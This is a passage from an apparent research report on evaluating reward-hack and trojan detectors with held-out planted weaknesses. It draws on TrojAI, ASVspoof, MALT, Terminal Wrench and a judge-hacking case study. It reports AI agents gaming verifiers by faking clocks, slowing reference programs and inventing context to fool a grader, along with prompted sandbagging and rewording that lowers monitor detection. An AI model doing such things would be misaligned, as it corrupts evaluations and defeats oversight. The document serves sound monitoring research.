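As a compromise, the organisers can publish most families after each round but keep at least one, the anchor family, secret throughout the programme. Because the anchor appears in every round, a change in the score on it can't come from a change of family. The scorers should keep the anchor's results to themselves until the programme ends, since reporting them after each round would gradually let developers tune their methods to it. However, results on a single anchor don't measure how difficult the other families were, and a method may happen to suit that anchor.

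### A schedule for ten families

Suppose the organisers have ten families. They keep A as the anchor and test three fresh families in each round.

| Round | Anchor | Fresh families, released after scoring | Unused families left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, C, D | 6 |
| 2 | A | E, F, G | 3 |
| 3 | A | H, I, J | 0 |

The stock of families runs out after round three. To continue at this pace, the organisers must build three new families per round. If they build two after each round, they will first run short in round eight, or in round five if they build only one.

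Rotation also makes each round a weaker test, because it uses fewer families. By the formula in the previous section, a method that catches all three fresh families in a round could still miss up to 63 per cent of all families, compared with 26 per cent if it had caught all ten in a single round. Organisers with ten families should therefore rotate them only if they expect to test later versions of the method. If they have one finished method, they should use all ten in a single test.

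The schedule has another flaw if developers know all ten families, because after round two they can work out by elimination that the next test will consist of A, H, I and J. The organisers should therefore keep the list secret, or make it much longer than they need and choose each round's families from it at random.

### Comparing rounds of unequal difficulty

Suppose a method scores 0.80 on the round-one families, and its successor scores 0.70 on the round-two families. The organisers have kept a frozen copy of the old method, which scores only 0.55 on the round-two families. The successor is therefore 0.15 better on the same families, even though its score is 0.10 lower than the old method's score in round one.

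The apparent loss combines two changes:

0.70 − 0.80 = (0.55 − 0.80) + (0.70 − 0.55) = −0.25 + 0.15.

The old method's score fell by 0.25 when the families changed. Harder families probably explain much of the drop, but if the old method was the best of many entries in round one, its 0.80 there was probably partly luck. On the new families, the successor scored 0.15 higher than the old method. Running the successor on the round-one families would be a poor substitute for this comparison, because its developers could tune on those families once they were released.

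With only three families, the advantage is still uncertain. The results might look like this:

| Round-two family | Frozen old method | Successor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.35 | 0.60 | +0.25 |
| F | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| G | 0.70 | 0.75 | +0.05 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.70 | +0.15 |

The successor does better on every family, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for its average advantage runs from about −0.10 to +0.40. The organisers can narrow this interval by running the same two frozen methods on the families of later rounds. The evidence for a method is also stronger if it stays frozen from round one and catches all nine fresh families, because the upper limit on its miss rate falls to 28 per cent.

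The successor's developers had three more families to learn from than the old method's developers. If the method is a trained detector, the organisers can measure how much this helped by retraining the old design on the released families. If the retrained version scores 0.66 in round two, 0.11 of the 0.15 gain comes from the extra examples and 0.04 from the new design.

A frozen copy must include the prompts, alarm thresholds and any language model that the method uses. Developers can't fully freeze a method that calls a commercial model, because the provider may change or withdraw that model. The organisers should keep the input format the same between rounds, since a new format alone could make the old method fail and exaggerate its successor's improvement.

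### TrojAI: a new kind of trigger in each round

TrojAI was a programme of IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. It tested methods for finding trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has trained into a model to appear in response to a particular trigger. A model that classifies traffic signs might misread a sign whenever a red polygon appears on it. The programme's test had planted faults, clean models for comparison and a secret answer key, so its structure is similar to that of a test on judge weaknesses, although a trojan is not a weakness in an evaluator.

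*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme that produced 27 datasets between June 2020 and December 2024, containing 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. In a typical detection round, teams received a labelled training set and submitted detectors as software packages to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran them on a secret test set. Teams could submit about every twelve hours. NIST kept a further holdout set to check whether teams had overfitted to the test set.

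Early image triggers were coloured polygons, and later ones included colour filters over a whole image. The filters were useful because many detectors searched for a small patch that changed the model's answer. In text, the organisers began with fixed phrases that produced fixed responses. They later trained language models to answer a question correctly and then drift into advertising an invented product.

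However, developers received examples of each new kind of trigger before the test. According to *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021), the test models came from the same distribution as that round's training models. The official scores therefore measured how well a team could adapt to a new kind of trigger once it had labelled examples, not how well an existing detector handled a trigger its developers had never studied.

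Reese and colleagues ran the detectors from rounds two, three and four on one another's models, all of which were image classifiers. One team's round-two detectors did well on their own round, transferred only slightly to round three, and did poorly on round four. Another team's round-three detectors did well on round-three models but poorly on those from rounds two and four. No team that Reese and colleagues discuss had detectors from an earlier round that did well on a later one.

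Transfer to earlier rounds was better. One team's round-four detectors did well on round two and reasonably on round three. Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the programme, since the team's submissions had become more general with each round. But the team had already worked on the earlier rounds, so the result may show only that its newer detectors still handled familiar triggers.

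The holdout set would not have revealed this problem, because it contained the same kinds of trigger as the test set. A detector tuned closely to those kinds could do equally well on both. In round four, the detectors did not score clearly better on the test set than on the holdout set, so repeated submissions had apparently not led to much overfitting to the test set.

The organisers later made the training sets much smaller to encourage more general methods. The June 2020 round supplied 1,000 training models, and a language-model round in April 2024 supplied 12. The four best detectors in the 2024 round separated its 12 test models perfectly. On another set of models, whose triggers worked less reliably, their scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In a round on question answering, by contrast, a similar change lowered the typical detector's AUROC by less than 0.05.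 A new family should include both weak and strong instances, because a detector may handle only the strong ones.

Reese and colleagues conclude that teams learned to use earlier rounds to make their detectors more general, but that overfitting to the characteristics of a particular round remained a problem. The programme had no parallel group working on a fixed set of triggers, so it can't show how much rotation contributed to the improvement.

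### ASVspoof: unfamiliar attacks within a round

ASVspoof is a series of challenges, first held in 2015, for systems that detect fake speech. Fake speech can fool automatic speaker verification, which checks a person's identity by voice. The 2015 edition covered synthetic speech and voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's. The 2017 edition covered replayed recordings, and the 2019 edition covered all three.

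In the 2019 ASVspoof track on synthetic and converted speech, developers trained and tuned their detectors on six attacks. The final test used thirteen attacks, eleven of which were unknown to the developers (Todisco, Wang and colleagues, 2019, *ASVspoof 2019*). The two known attacks were not exact repeats either, because their algorithms had been trained on different data, according to *Spooftral* (2026). ASVspoof's results, unlike TrojAI's official scores, thus measured performance on unfamiliar attacks within a single round.

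Of the 48 teams, 27 beat the better of the two baseline detectors. The best team had an equal error rate, the point at which a detector rejects genuine speech at the same rate as it accepts fake speech, of 0.22 per cent. That baseline's was 8.09 per cent. Only seven teams got below 5 per cent, so good performance on unfamiliar attacks was possible but uncommon.

The hardest attack to detect was new, although it posed little threat to the speaker-verification system. Three other new attacks were both threatening and hard to detect. But some new attacks that used similarly advanced speech generators were easier to detect, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the differences.

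Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues (2019), in a companion paper also titled *ASVspoof 2019*, explain that the organisers withheld the description of the attacks during the evaluation because real defenders don't know in advance which attack they will face. The organisers published the details afterwards. The paper also cites considerable changes in speech technology since 2015 as a reason for rotation. A permanent secret set from that year would have tested detectors on outdated fakes, even if it had never leaked.

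*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) notes that each edition of ASVspoof has introduced new types of attack. The fifth edition, which Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) describe in *ASVspoof 5*, used eight attacks for training, eight others for development and sixteen more for the final test. The three sets were formally separate, but seven of the final sixteen attacks built on one from the development set, for example by adding a filter designed to fool detectors. An eighth used a pre-trained version of a speech system from that set. Counting all sixteen as new families would overstate how much of the test was unfamiliar.

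The fifth edition also replaced the source speech and changed the main measure of detector performance. Earlier editions used about 100 speakers recorded in a specially insulated room, while the new one used more than 4,000 speakers recorded with many kinds of equipment. Comparing scores with those from 2019 therefore can't show whether detectors have improved, unless somebody runs the old detectors on the new data.

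### Choosing tests when developers adapt

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper from Stanford and Harvard, models evaluation as a game to examine how the choice of tests affects developers' work. An evaluator first announces how it will choose and score the tests. A developer then decides what to work on, and finally the evaluator draws the tests and publishes a score. The evaluator wants good performance on everything that matters to society but has tests for only part of it.

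If the tests are fixed and public, the developer gains nothing from working on anything else. If the evaluator draws them at random from a private set, the developer does best to prepare for every test it considers possible, in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is. The developer may then work even on areas the evaluator has no test for, as long as it believes such a test might exist.

The same reasoning applies to held-out families. If developers notice that organisers plant only surface preferences and incomplete checks, they will prepare for those two families, even if the organisers draw the exact variants at random. A secret draw encourages broader work only if developers have reason to expect a broad range of families.

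Each round also teaches developers what the evaluator tends to test. Truong and colleagues derive an upper bound on the resulting loss, which grows in proportion to

kt/(kt + N),

where k is the number of tests revealed per round, t is the number of rounds, and N is the number of relevant tests in existence. With 30 relevant families and three revealed per round, the bound reaches 23 per cent of its maximum after three rounds and 50 per cent after ten. Revealing fewer families slows this growth but makes each score noisier.

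Drawing fresh tests from the same narrow range does not solve the problem, because developers eventually learn the range. The evaluator also has to find what its tests miss and shift them in that direction. If it moves a fifth of its testing weight towards a newly discovered gap in each round, the paper's approximation for the example with 30 families levels off at about a third of the maximum. Organisers of held-out tests therefore gain much more from adding a judge that lacks the log of the model's actions than from replacing a preference for long answers with a preference for bullet points.

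Truong and colleagues checked the theory in a simulation based on 48 AI systems' answers to MMLU-Pro, a collection of questions from many subjects. They reduced the questions to eight underlying skills and gave the simulated evaluator tests for only four. Over 200 rounds, the developer's specialisation kept growing if the evaluator never corrected its choice of tests. With correction, it rose and then fell. The worst results came when the evaluator revealed many tests and updated them slowly. No real developers took part, so the simulation supports the argument's logic but doesn't show how strongly real teams would respond.

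### The case against rotation

Every new family requires faulty variants, controls and checks that training produced the intended fault. With four variants and four controls per family, three families require 24 successful training runs per round, plus any that are wasted. In addition to the models in its official datasets, TrojAI trained 28,235 that failed its quality requirements or were surplus. Truong and colleagues point out that HELM, a broad benchmark of language models, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, although researchers published hundreds every year. At that pace of four a year, a programme that needs three new families per round could run about one round a year.

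Rotation also makes results harder to compare and reproduce. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) criticises the fifth ASVspoof edition on both grounds, partly because its attacks keep evolving and the organisers have not fully disclosed how they made them. TrojAI changed its main measure from cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, to AUROC. Even rounds with the same measure can be hard to compare. In *Baseline Pruning-Based Approach to Trojan Detection in Neural Networks* (2021), a simple detector correctly classified 69.73 per cent of models in round one and 82.41 per cent in round two, although the organisers intended later rounds to be harder. The researchers seem to have chosen the detector's settings separately for each round, so it isn't clear whether the second round was easier or the settings were better. Frozen methods solve most of this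 problem, but only if the organisers plan for them from the start.

The hardest objection to answer is that there are too few families to rotate. Only seven recur in the literature, so a programme that needs three new ones per round will soon run short. The planters may then split old families into smaller ones, or invent weaknesses that no real evaluator would have, such as a reward for answers in which every fourth word starts with the same letter. A monitor that misses this weakness may still be very good at finding real faults, and developers who add a check for it spend time on a problem that exists only in the test.

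Organisers can limit this by setting an entry requirement before they look for new families. They might require the planters to explain how a competent team could introduce the weakness by accident, and ask someone outside the project to judge whether the explanation is believable. If too few families pass, the organisers should postpone the round and keep the old results, clearly dated.

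## Does success on held-out planted weaknesses carry over to natural ones?

A critic can object that held-out tests cover only weaknesses that researchers thought of and managed to plant, while a method in use has to deal with weaknesses that arise by mistake. Adding more planted families would not answer this objection, because researchers would have to think of and plant those too. Researchers mostly plant simple weaknesses, so a method could pass every held-out test and still miss much of what goes wrong in practice.

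### A warning from software bugs

Research on software bugs gives some support to this objection. Labelled real bugs are scarce, so most developers of learned bug detectors train and test them on artificial bugs inserted into correct programs. According to *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022), such detectors can exceed 90 per cent accuracy on artificial bugs, but when they scan real code, fewer than 10 per cent of their warnings are correct.

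The two figures measure different things, which exaggerates the gap. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of bugs and wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound functions. If half the functions in a test set have bugs, it classifies 90 per cent of them correctly. If only 100 of 10,000 functions have bugs, it gives 90 correct warnings and 990 false ones, so only 8 per cent of its warnings are correct. The rarity of real bugs could therefore explain much of the drop. But the researchers also found that training the detectors first on artificial bugs and then on real ones made them far more useful, so the artificial bugs were a reasonable start for training even though results on them were a poor guide to performance in use.

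### What a planted test can still show

Testing on a held-out family of planted weaknesses can still show that a method was tuned narrowly, even if no real judge has those weaknesses. For example, it can expose a monitor that only searches for copied test values.

A held-out test can also refute a developer's claim that a method finds faults in general, if the method misses even one realistic family of them. A method that fails may still be useful for a narrower job, such as detecting hardcoding. Passing is weaker evidence, because planted faults are often easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note, for example, that models which confess freely are trivial to detect and a poor stand-in for models that conceal their faults.

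The third reply is to add a final layer of weaknesses that the organisers did not plant. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, did something similar for verifiers, the test scripts that score an AI agent's work. One copy of Gemini 3 Flash tried to pass a verifier without doing the task, another patched the verifier to block the trick, and a check confirmed that an honest solution still passed. The researchers then gave a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, descriptions of exploits that other teams had reported publicly.

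On KernelBench, which asks for fast programs for graphics processors, the patches cut the success rate of these reported exploits from 62 per cent to zero. On 77 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench, they cut it only from 50 to 39 per cent. When the same attacker worked without the descriptions, the patches cut its success rate on Terminal Bench from 39 to 17 per cent. The patches there blocked more than half of the attacks the model devised itself, but only about a fifth of those based on other people's discoveries. This may be partly because the descriptions made the attacker stronger. Still, a team that tested without the reported exploits would have overestimated how well its patches worked.

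### A judge hacked by accident

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Jinyan Su, 2026) describes a natural weakness in unusual detail. Su was comparing mixtures of rewards in sixteen training runs on four models. In four of the runs, the whole reward came from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. GPT-4o received the model's answer and the correct one, and decided whether the model was right.

In one of these four runs, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the scores rose suddenly after about 400 training steps. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that Su had not used in training, the share of answers that GPT-4o marked correct rose from about 5 to about 95 per cent. Nothing similar happened in the other fifteen runs.

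The model had not learned the facts. GPT-4o marked 31.3 per cent of its answers correct on a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, but only 6.7 per cent of all the answers contained the reference answer or its main words. About 85 per cent of the answers marked correct contained neither. The post's opening summary applies the 6.7 per cent to the answers marked correct, which does not match its table. The post does not explain why GPT-4o marked so many fewer answers correct in this sample than the 95 per cent it marked correct during training.

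Random grading errors can't explain the result. When GPT-4o graded the same answers five times, at least 95 per cent received the same grade every time, so its errors are consistent enough for training to reinforce.

The trained model wrote longer answers, with headings, bold text and bullet points. To test whether this layout led to more answers being marked correct, Su had GPT-4o add it to the untrained model's answers without changing their content. The share marked correct rose from 5.3 to 17.3 per cent, and a second reformatting model raised it to 20.0 per cent. The trained model's share was 31.3 per cent, so layout seems to explain about half of the gap. The rest may come from length, or from invented background under the heading "Key context". Such background appeared in 55 per cent of the trained model's HotpotQA answers and in at most 13 per cent in any other run.

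### Which planted family would have helped?

Surface preferences are the closest match. A detector developed on judges that reward layout would probably respond to the headings, which appeared in 59 per cent of the model's HotpotQA answers. But other runs had headings in up to 22 per cent of their answers, so a detector that only looked for headings would raise many false alarms.

The invented background is more like the convincing wrong answers that a weak judge accepts because it can't solve the problem, although GPT-4o had the correct answer in its prompt and only had to compare. The accident seems to combine parts of both families, and a detector developed on either one might have caught only some of the answers.

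Researchers who wanted a model variant would probably have abandoned this judge, because three of the four models trained on the same reward never exploited it and the fourth took about 400 steps to start. The accident illustrates the critic's point, because the usual practice of selecting weaknesses that models learn quickly would have excluded it.

A more general procedure might have done better than a detector for any one family. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI agent that looks for hacking without being told about the biases the researchers planted in the judge. The agent receives the prompts, answers, scoring criteria and visible scores from successive stages of training. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a shortcut, measures how often it occurs and looks for the step at which it began.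 If the agent compared answers from before and after step 400 in Su's run, it should detect the new headings and invented context, though nobody has tested this.

Su used a simpler check that compared the judge's verdicts with a text search for the reference answer. It needed no planted family, but it works only when a reference answer exists. Su later replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one and has not observed the behaviour since. The accident therefore provides only one faulty model for testing, and success or failure on it would be weak evidence about natural weaknesses in general.

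### MALT: natural hacking and prompted sabotage

Larger collections exist, but they are only partly natural. METR's *MALT* (2025) contains 10,919 transcripts of AI agents working on software and research tasks. In 103 of them, the agent bypassed or ignored the task's constraints without being prompted to. One agent, asked to speed up a training script, submitted a link to the original model instead of training anything. In another 1,505, METR had instructed the agent to underperform on purpose (sandbagging), for example by sabotaging the task.

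Monitors did better on the natural behaviour. The best AUROC was 0.96 for reward hacking, which was all natural, and 0.91 for sandbagging, which was almost all prompted. At a 5 per cent false alarm rate, the best monitors caught 87 per cent of the reward hacking and 78 per cent of the sandbagging.

The two groups differ in behaviour as well as origin, so this does not show that natural faults are easier to detect. A reward hack usually leaves evidence in the code, while deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) can look like an honest failure. A fair comparison would need natural and prompted examples of the same behaviour, but METR found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging and had little success prompting models to hack rewards.

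The lower scores that Quan and colleagues report on MALT don't settle the question either. More than half of the 286 faulty runs they selected must be prompted sabotage, because MALT has at most 137 natural runs with the other labels they used.

METR's search also favoured natural hacks that were easy to notice. Staff looked for unusual scores and for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and used models to help classify transcripts. People reviewed every hack before METR included it. A hack with an ordinary score and no suspicious wording could easily have escaped this search.

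Monitors sometimes missed even blatant cases. An agent that had to speed up a program replaced the computer's clock with one that ran a thousand times slower, and described this in a comment as a "performance trick". The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of zero and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. METR itself considers a strong result on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real-world risks.

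### Terminal Wrench: natural flaws, prompted hacks

Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, collected verifier flaws that nobody had planted. They took 1,860 command-line tasks from five public benchmarks and told three frontier models to pass each task's verifier without solving the task as intended. After more than 40,000 attempts and a second, more thorough round, they confirmed that 331 tasks could be hacked. The collection includes 3,632 successful hacks and 2,352 honest solutions from agents that were not told to hack.

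The researchers sorted the hacks into eleven categories, and one hack can belong to several. The table below matches each category to the most similar plantable family. The matching is rough because the categories describe behaviour rather than evaluators.

| Closest plantable family | Exploit categories, with the number of hacks |
|---|---|
| Incomplete checks | Code that passes but does no real work (2,243); made-up outputs (1,071); following the letter of the task against its purpose (849); a method far too simple for the task (339) |
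| A grader the model can alter | Replaced system programs (428); altered shared files or settings (322); faked timers or scores (236) |
| Leaked answers | Reading the verifier's code or the answer key (529) |
| Surface preferences | Dead code with the right keywords (312) |
| No clear match | Weakened security (80); an exploit presented as legitimate (38) |

Only about 2 per cent of the category labels have no clear match, which is encouraging for planted tests. However, test scripts scored every task in the collection, so the collection could not include a judge that prefers flattery or lacks a document. It also leaves out any flaw that the three models did not find.

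A familiar family of weaknesses can still contain instances that are hard to detect. Bercovich and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as a monitor on three versions of each hack. The AUROC was 0.97 on the full transcript, 0.95 after a model had removed explicit mentions of hacking from the agent's commentary, and 0.92 without any commentary. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the detection rate fell from 82 to 62 and then to 44 per cent. Rewording the commentary reduced the AUROC most for hacks that used oversimplified methods (by 0.04) and hacks that followed only the literal wording of the task (by 0.03). Both types belong to the incomplete-checks family, which is one of the easiest to plant. A developer who had tested only on copied test values might have considered that family solved.

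The high scores on the full transcripts are also partly due to the instruction to hack. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) points out that these transcripts still contained that instruction. A simple classifier that counted words in the first two steps had an AUROC of about 0.97, as high as the monitor's. A language model found that 34.3 per cent of the reworded transcripts still revealed the agent's assignment, with phrases such as "authorized Red Team QA Agent".

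Belenky and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to score runs in which agents had received the instruction but had not hacked successfully. The median suspicion score was 0.94, compared with 0.05 for agents that never received the instruction. About half of these runs earned no reward, and some of those may have been real attempts to hack. The rest of the runs solved the task legitimately. The monitor may therefore be responding partly to the instruction, which would be absent from a natural hack.

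### Labels when nobody planted the fault

Natural faults come without ground-truth labels, and *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) notes that other influences on them are hard to control. Someone has to decide afterwards whether a fault occurred, usually by searching for suspicious cases and reviewing them. This corrects false positives more reliably than it finds missed faults.

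For Terminal Wrench, a language model labelled 75 per cent of the 4,848 passing attempts as hacks. Zhong and colleagues, who include several of the dataset's creators, checked the first 49 environments with at least one labelled hack and found no false positives. If those 49 were a random sample, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the share of environments with false positives would be about 6 per cent. They did not check the attempts that the model had labelled legitimate, so if the model and the monitor miss the same subtle hacks, neither the labels nor the monitor's score will show it. The number of hackable environments also changed, from 331 in the original paper to 323 in the later one.

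MALT has a similar problem with its clean transcripts. People reviewed 1,014 of them, and another 8,229 are only presumed clean. METR expects about 6 per cent of the presumed-clean transcripts to be mislabelled. That would be about 490 transcripts, almost five times the number of known natural reward hacks. A perfect monitor would flag all the mislabelled transcripts and so appear to have a false-alarm rate of about 6 per cent. METR avoids this by reporting monitor results only on reviewed transcripts.

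The definition of a fault can also change the count. MALT labels an attempt as faulty even if it fails, while Terminal Wrench counts a hack only if it earned the reward. Ordinary use is the most natural source of faults, and *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding transcripts. But users rarely provide a reference answer, so reviewers also have to work out what the user wanted.

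### How much remains unseen?

A collection of natural exploits can give a rough idea of what share of future ones will be unfamiliar. Suppose the organisers have 40 exploits, and eight are the only one from their family. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is that 8/40, or 20 per cent, of further exploits will come from unseen families.

To understand why, take one exploit out of the collection and treat it as the next to arrive. Its family is new only if none of the other 39 exploits belongs to it, and this is true for eight of the 40. In the notation of *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), slightly simplified, the estimate is

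GT = F₁/n,

where n is the number of exploits and F₁ is the number of families that appear exactly once. It estimates a share of future exploits. It does not estimate how many families are still missing or how much harm they could do.

With 40 exploits, the estimate is very uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the true share M satisfies

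|M − GT| ≤ 1/n + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/n).

For 40 exploits and 95 per cent confidence, the right-hand side is 0.83, so the guarantee allows any share from zero to 100 per cent. A margin of 10 percentage points would require about 2,600 exploits. The guarantee is cautious and the typical error should be smaller, but the 20 per cent is still a rough estimate.

The estimate also assumes that the exploits are independent draws from one unchanging population, and that each belongs to one family. The result depends on how finely the organisers divide exploits into families. The smallest of Terminal Wrench's eleven categories has 38 hacks, so using those categories as families would give an estimate of zero. If every task counted as its own family, any exploit found on a new task would belong to a new family, and the estimate for that task would be useless. The organisers should therefore define the families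 before they count. The count also omits exploits that nobody noticed.

Software testers use the same estimate in fuzzing, where they run a program on many automatically generated inputs to find errors. *STADS* (2018) uses the chance that the next input reveals new program behaviour as an upper bound on the chance that it reveals a new vulnerability. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) restricts such estimates to attackers whose resources and tools are no better than the tester's.

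A KernelBench task shows why that restriction matters. A program's score there depends on its speed relative to a reference program. In two attempts, hackers that could read the verifier's code slowed the reference down, and one obtained a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Hackers without access to the code never did this in 49 attempts. An estimate based on those 49 attempts would not apply to a better-informed attacker.

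A model that adapts also breaks the assumption that the population stays the same. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz studied fuzzers that use earlier discoveries to choose later inputs. They found that the usual risk estimates were substantially too low for these fuzzers, and that an engineer might have to test orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

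Reinforcement learning could produce a similar error. Once an exploit earns rewards, the model repeats it, so 40 exploits from late in a run might all belong to one family. The Good–Turing estimate would be zero, even though the model could start to use another exploit if developers closed that loophole. Zhong and colleagues observed this pattern when each patch to a verifier exposed the next exploit. The 20 per cent in the example applies only to similar models on the same tasks with the same evaluator, and is probably too low for a model that has adapted.

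### What developers lose

Developers can't learn from the families that organisers withhold, whether natural or planted, and this can make the finished method worse. The introspection adapters described earlier improved greatly when their training covered more categories of behaviour, and the bug detectors became useful only after training on real bugs. Developers may also need several examples per family. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the Good–Turing approach to count situations with too few examples, as well as those with none.

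The conflict is greatest for natural weaknesses because there are so few of them. METR keeps about a third of MALT's transcripts private, partly so they can serve as a held-out set. In the example with 40 exploits, eight families have only one exploit each. If developers train on that exploit, nobody can use it to test whether the method handles an unfamiliar family, but if the organisers withhold it, the developers have no example of that family.

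As in the rotation schedule, organisers can resolve part of this conflict by testing a frozen method first and releasing the exploits afterwards. Developers who retrain on the exploits will usually get a better method, but they can't claim the old score for it. If an exploit is already causing harm in a deployed system, developers should receive it immediately, even though this removes it from the final test.
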